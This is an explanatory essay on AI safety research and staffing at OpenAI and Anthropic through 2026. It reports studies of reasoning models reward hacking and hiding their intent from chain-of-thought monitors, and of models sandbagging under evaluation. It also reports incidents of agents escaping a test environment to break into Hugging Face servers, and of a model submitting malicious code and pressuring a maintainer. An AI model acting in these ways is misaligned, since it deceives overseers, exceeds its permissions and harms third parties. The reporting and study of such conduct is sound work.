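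Baker and Gao, both from the old Superalignment team, worked with Madry and others on *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for instance by writing programs that quit before the tests could run, which the system recorded as passes. They used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for the cheating. GPT-4o caught about 60% of the cases when it could see only what the reasoning model did, and about 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning, which often said that it was going to cheat.

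The researchers then tried penalizing the model during training for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They therefore advised developers not to train models to have innocent-looking reasoning, even if this left some misbehavior uncorrected, because such training would make the reasoning useless as a warning.

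This study is the clearest case of Superalignment's work continuing at OpenAI. It used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, much as the team's 2023 experiments had, and examined a failure that would get worse as models became more capable.

**Training against scheming.** A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers don't share while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). They taught o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against covert action, such as withholding important information from a user, then tested them in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. In one test, a model learned that it might not be released if it did too well on a chemistry exam,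 and the researchers checked whether it gave wrong answers on purpose.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is about a thirtyfold reduction. A rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 covert actions in a million similar situations, though the tests weren't meant to be typical of ordinary use. A more serious problem was that, after training, the models' reasoning more often included statements that they were probably being tested. The researchers altered this reasoning and found that the models behaved better when it described the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing the tests rather than from a change in the models' aims, and the study couldn't establish how much.

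In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, such as making drugs or weapons.

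Anthropic published its half on the blog of its Alignment Science team. Leike, who had accused OpenAI of neglecting safety a year earlier, co-led that team, which reported favorably on OpenAI's o3. Neither company had much reason to flatter the other, so this is better evidence about o3 than OpenAI's own tests would be. The mixed results for the two GPT models are equally credible.

These studies are strong evidence that OpenAI didn't stop doing serious alignment research in 2024. Two of them report failures that a company interested only in its image would have left out. But they mostly deal with behavior that a person can recognize once someone points it out, such as a faked test or a hidden fact. Leike and Sutskever had founded Superalignment to deal with AI output that people can't judge at all, and OpenAI has published less on that since they left. This focus on recognizable behavior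 is roughly what Altman and Greg Brockman had called for in their reply to Leike, in which they also wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By 2026 Altman was blunter, telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety and promising only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as quoted by Tech Brew.

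### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

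The evidence doesn't show that this resulted directly from losing half of the AGI safety staff two years earlier, partly because those who left had done different work. Most of the technical staff who left in 2024 had studied how to train and supervise future models. Keeping agents inside a test environment depends more on computer security, and on someone watching what the agents do. The former staff's research might eventually have helped, since the Superalignment plan included automated searches for bad behavior, but no public account identifies a safeguard that one of them proposed and OpenAI then dropped.

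OpenAI had also hired new specialists by the time METR was investigating. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors on a well-known 2025 paper about monitoring models through their written reasoning, when Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both were at OpenAI by the summer or autumn of 2026. The company may have given these specialists too little authority or time.

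Anthropic, which hired more of the 2024 leavers than anyone else, also had safety problems. In February 2026, it reported "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in its safety report on a new model (Tech Brew, 2026). In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported that during a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test itself, with some safeguards off, so the incident is not equivalent to OpenAI's. Still, if losing these researchers were enough to explain OpenAI's failure, Anthropic should have largely avoided similar ones.

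One simpler explanation is that the agents of 2026 were far more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2024 and could find ways out of an environment that would have contained earlier models. Another is that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, and Chen admitted that month that this had made safety harder to coordinate.

The departures may still have made a difference. Senior people who can persuade a chief executive to wait are hard to replace, and OpenAI might have tested its agents more cautiously if Leike and Brundage had stayed. To establish that, an investigator would need records of who asked for what before the test and who refused. Without those records, the 2024 departures are at most one possible cause among several.

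### Dismissals and a resignation in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. On October 9, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

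Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other AI companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three of them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation."

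Both sides may be describing the same events. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a disagreement about how staff may work with outside evaluators. An employee assigned to inform an investigator could break a confidentiality rule while doing that job well, especially if the rule is vague. OpenAI hasn't said which information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a document he had shared with outside researchers, and he and the company disagreed about why he was fired.

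The three also warned that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. This could happen even if OpenAI had done nothing wrong, because staff who don't know what their colleagues were fired for are safest telling evaluators as little as possible.

David Robinson's resignation became public on October 3. He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that, in an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that advanced AI needed safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

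Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) that he gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The argument is strongest for rare, severe accidents, because learning from mistakes works badly if the first serious one does damage that nobody can reverse. It works well when mistakes are small and reversible, as when a chatbot gives bad advice about a recipe.

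Iterative deployment was already OpenAI's policy before 2024, while Leike, Sutskever and Brundage still worked there, so Robinson's explanation for the failures is at least partly an alternative to blaming their departure. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That may be true of particular models, but it doesn't address the objection that OpenAI finds many of its problems only after something has gone wrong.

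Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company." Rapid hiring accounts for much of that, and also means that few of the people now making safety decisions at OpenAI were there when Superalignment began. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

### Evaluators inside the company

The dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication,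 according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Outside groups had tested OpenAI's models for years, usually shortly before a release and with limited access. An embedded assessor could also see how the company makes decisions. This is closer to the auditing that Brundage has promoted since he left, but he wants auditors to follow a common standard, and each embedded assessor negotiates its own terms with OpenAI.

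OpenAI also can't dissolve the assessors or move their staff to other teams, as it could with Superalignment and AGI Readiness. If it stopped cooperating, METR and the others would still exist and could say so. But they depend on OpenAI's employees for much of what they learn, and those employees had just watched the company fire a colleague who said the reason was how he had talked to METR.

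## Whether gathering safety researchers in a few places helps or harms

Anthropic hired at least a third of the known 2024 leavers, including half of the technical staff among them. Whether this helped depends on what they could do together that they couldn't do apart, and on what OpenAI and the rest of the field lost.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for about seven years before leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision and the reasons against it. One was that Anthropic might already be taking too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink, discourage criticism of the company and leave the field exposed if Anthropic failed. He considered this a real concern but joined anyway.

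### Expertise, models and influence

Researchers who work side by side can check one another's results and pick up unfinished ideas. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team did this at Anthropic, where they returned to their 2023 experiments with new methods. Nobody has measured how much slower this work would have gone if they had worked separately.

Gathering safety researchers in a few places produces more research if output per person rises as a team grows, and less if it falls. In 2025, by one rough count, Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers and OpenAI had 15. Suppose seven of the 40 had been at OpenAI instead, so that the teams had 33 and 22. If output grows with the square root of team size, moving those seven to Anthropic lowers the combined output by about 2%. If output grows a little faster than team size (size to the power of 1.2), the same move raises it by about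 2%. The effect is small either way, assuming the seven are of average ability. Published research also helps both companies, wherever its authors work. Where the seven work therefore matters less for the amount of research than for who has access to the best models and who can influence a company's decisions.

Access matters most for studying unreleased models and a company's private training methods. For example, only researchers who could use Anthropic's own training system could have discovered that the AI agents' ideas barely helped there. But much of safety research doesn't need a frontier model. Anthropic's August 2026 study used small open models, and anyone can now download much larger ones.

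Even with both advantages, Anthropic has not solved the problem that Superalignment set out to solve. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). This is a weak argument against gathering researchers, since they might have made no more progress apart, but it should lower expectations of what gathering can achieve.

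Carlsmith relied more on Anthropic's potential influence. A leading developer can set safety norms for the industry, publish evidence of dangerous behavior in its models and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He added that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, since some might be strengthening safety work at other companies. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic acting at great cost to its business.

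Anthropic has since made some sacrifices for safety. Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee who doubts that the company has been good for the world, still credits it with delaying its next major training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work (Zarkesh, 2026, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*). But Anthropic also removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*).

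The Superalignment team's experience shows the risk of relying on influence. The chief scientist co-led the team, yet it couldn't get the computing power it had been promised. Anthropic's leaders probably agree with their safety staff more than OpenAI's leaders did with theirs. That removes one obstacle, but commercial pressure can still change the decisions of people who take the risks seriously.

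### What other companies lose

Every safety researcher who leaves OpenAI makes it easier for the company to ignore those who remain. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that people focused on AGI safety there were being "increasingly marginalized", and that the removal of three safety-minded directors after the board crisis had "sealed the deal". OpenAI also lost practical skills. Goldman pointed out that some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or helping someone make a biological weapon came from researchers studying AGI.

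The usual reply is that the researchers who left had already stopped winning arguments at OpenAI. Kokotajlo regretted not leaving sooner. Someone whose objections never change a decision may do more good elsewhere. This is a better argument for leaving OpenAI than for joining Anthropic. A 41st safety researcher would have enlarged Anthropic's team by 2.5%, while one more at xAI, which had two or three in 2026, would have enlarged its team by at least a third. But the extra person at xAI might have had no influence, and few people would take that risk.

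Researchers could also start a new company. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a "safer" laboratory with a nonprofit board that can fire the chief executive, and a voluntary safety policy with enough "wiggle room" to stay in the race. The joke is that researchers have already tried this, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The serious objection is that researchers who found a company because they distrust the existing ones add another competitor. This applies to Anthropic's founders and to Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, but much less to Jan Leike and the others who joined an existing company.

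### Outside scrutiny and money

The groups that evaluate AI companies hire from the same pool of people as those companies. METR had 31 technical safety staff in 2025, so losing even three or four recruits to Anthropic would matter.

People who join a company also accept limits on what they can say. Carlsmith agreed to get approval for writing about his own work at Anthropic but kept the right to publish on other subjects if he spoke only for himself. He expected confidentiality and social pressure to restrict him somewhat anyway. In the essay describing these terms, he still wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

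Some of Anthropic's existing staff have been equally direct. When a colleague resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Their statements show that employees can discuss the danger, but neither man was contradicting Anthropic, which also says AI is dangerous. A harder test would be whether an employee could publicly oppose a particular release.

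Owning shares makes that harder. Anthropic was preparing to go public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. Employees who decide that a model is too dangerous to release may lose money as a result. In the discussion after his essay, Carlsmith said he would accept shares for now, partly because he could donate much of the money, and might give them up later. One Anthropic employee thought that friends, status and a secure job biased him more than his shares did. He may be right, but people are poor judges of what biases them.

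Some people act against their financial interest, as Todor Markov did when he criticized OpenAI while holding its shares. But he had already left the company, so his example is weak evidence about what current employees who hold shares keep to themselves.

Kokotajlo thought incentives and colleagues' opinions reinforced each other. He told Goldman that what people at a company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks and on what they stand to gain. He was not surprised that AI companies concluded humanity would benefit if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized." He was warning those still at OpenAI, but the argument fits Anthropic at least as well. The argument is hard to test from outside, because people who already share a company's views are more likely to join it. Former employees can at least compare what they believed before and after they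 left.

### Departures from Anthropic in 2026

Several people left Anthropic in 2026 and criticized the race to build more powerful AI. No report identifies any of them as having left OpenAI in 2024.

Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI, but apparently stayed until 2026. He resigned from Anthropic in September after only four months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, not on safety. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and left the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake.

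Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so resigning cost him money. He still held OpenAI shares, which might have given him a reason to criticize Anthropic, but he criticized both companies. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would have to if the race continued.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that governments won't find the will to slow AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to report more of their progress and accidents, and to let independent groups check that they follow adequate safety rules. He also thought Anthropic was partly lucky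 not to have had an incident as serious as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Benton's move is a small example of the field spreading out again. It also gives METR someone who knows how Anthropic's safety team works, though METR will have to consider whether he can fairly assess his former colleagues.

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led an infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026 and published his letter in November. It describes how a shared belief could lead a well-meaning company astray:

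1. Employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to use powerful AI well.
2. It therefore seems good for the world if Anthropic stays ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety.
3. The compromises are easiest to justify if the competitors are untrustworthy, so employees have a reason to think badly of them.
4. That distrust makes it harder for the companies to agree to slow down together.

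Zarkesh saw this in Anthropic's history. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. He wrote that until he left, he hadn't understood how motivated his own reasoning was.

Coxon gave a similar account in September, when he told Axios that Anthropic perhaps had "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The account is more credible because a recent arrival and someone who had stayed for almost two years agree on it. But Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations after leaving with people outside Anthropic, who could have influenced him just as his old colleagues had. He had doubts before he resigned, which makes it less likely that their influence explains everything.

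At least one other senior safety researcher left. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned earlier in the year with a letter about a world "in peril", as Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Even so, Zarkesh observed that few people leave Anthropic, and the available hiring data support this. The views of a few critics who published their reasons can't establish what most staff believe.

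### Do departures sort companies by belief?

If worried employees keep leaving one company for another, the gap between how seriously the two companies' staff take the risks of AI should widen. Coxon's comparison gives this idea some support. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were racing anyway.

Political donations offer a rough check. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They focused on donations to two congressional candidates who support AI regulation, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener (the sponsor of SB 1047) in San Francisco, but also looked at donations to political committees on both sides of the issue.

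| Recipient | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
| Scott Wiener's campaign | $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Committees favoring Bores or AI regulation | About $3 million from 6 people | $405,000 from 2 or 3 people |

The table leaves out the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a group that supports AI safety rules. Five of his employees, including Leike, gave it a combined $2.2 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $50 million to the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc. and to Leading the Future, which backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Leading the Future spent $6 million against Bores through another committee.

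The OpenAI employees who gave most therefore opposed their own president and sided with Anthropic's staff. They made up about a quarter of the two companies' combined donors to Bores and a third of those to Wiener. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone at OpenAI who worried about AI had left. The average gift to Bores was also similar, at about $5,600 from Anthropic's staff and $5,400 from OpenAI's.

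OpenAI had far fewer donors than Anthropic, although it had more employees in the years for which figures are available. Across the table's three rows, Anthropic's staff gave almost six times as much in total as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's staff gave at least $320,000 to federal campaigns and committees, but $250,000 of that was one engineer's donation to Public First.

An earlier analysis, Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, found a similar gap. It counted only direct donations to campaigns through March 2026. Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000 and OpenAI's more than $300,000.

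These figures have several weaknesses as a measure of belief:

- A few people gave most of the money. Six donors account for about 87% of the Anthropic total in the table, and two or three for 69% of OpenAI's.
- Donors are not typical employees. Seventeen people would have been only 1% of OpenAI's staff even in October 2024. Transformer found that many of OpenAI's largest donors appeared to work on safety, so the donations may reveal more about the remaining safety staff than about the company.
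- Some filings name the wrong employer. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. That is about 6% of its OpenAI total.
- Federal filings list donors only once they have given at least $200, so small gifts are missing.
- A donation can have other motives. Many of these employees live near San Francisco and could have supported Wiener for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. People who expect regulation to hurt a competitor more than their own employer could also support it.

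An OpenAI spokesperson said employees were free to donate and spoke only for themselves when they did. Anthropic's spokesperson told Transformer much the same.

Other evidence shows disagreement within OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to describe a dispute over the company's political activity. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were working there more than two years after Superalignment ended.

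The 2024 departures probably widened a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic that hiring and leadership would have produced anyway. Nobody has published comparable donation figures from before 2024, so the size of the increase is unknown. Enough worried people remain at OpenAI for internal dissent to matter, which weakens the objection that the gathering of safety researchers at Anthropic left other developers without dissenters.

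### METR's access to Anthropic

If a company's safety researchers share its blind spots, outsiders with enough access might notice what the researchers miss. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave them company hardware and desks, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

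METR's best-known review came five days later but did not use this access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The older terms allowed Anthropic to block publication or remove any passage, but it did neither.

Anthropic had concluded in a report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's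 monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

Anthropic had more of the field's alignment researchers than almost any other organization, but three outsiders reading a report still found weaknesses in its reasoning. If Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they are not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, gathering researchers there has not been the main protection so far.

METR went further on November 5, when it published two assessments based on much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that conclusion, whereas an employee who reached it might have had to raise it privately.

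The other was the study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which led Kokotajlo and his colleagues to revise their forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to keep other developers from learning anything that could speed them up.

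Withholding ways to speed up AI research may be justified, since publishing them could make the race worse. It also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which consideration mattered more. METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the public can learn METR's judgment but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

Outside checks also draw on the same small pool of people. By the 2025 count, six embedded staff would be about a fifth of METR's technical team, all working on one company. If they work inside Anthropic for long enough, they could come to share its assumptions. METR can reduce that risk by rotating its staff, but it would need more people to watch several companies this closely, and Anthropic and OpenAI are competing to hire the same people.

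### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

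The statement also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. Carlsmith had worried that each safety researcher who joins makes the company look more trustworthy, whether or not they approve of what it does. He published his reservations partly to limit that effect, but most recruits don't publish a detailed account of how far they trust the company.

*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) called the signers a "rare coalition". They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also named Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

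The breadth of this group is evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond any one camp. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic should do instead, because people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to stop can both object to the company's image. Irving's signature carries more weight than most on the technical question because he has led safety research at AI companies and in government.

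Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which governs when it should slow down or add protections. This response addresses the charge that Anthropic does little for safety, but not the complaint about its pledges, because the company had removed from that policy its commitment to pause unilaterally.

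The company's defense also compares it with its competitors, while the statement's standard is whether Anthropic is safe at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought both judgments could be right. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong "but I think still inadequate". A researcher leaving OpenAI could reasonably have chosen Anthropic as the better of the two employers. The same researcher could also have doubted that any company in the race would be careful enough, which is a reason to work at METR or in government instead.
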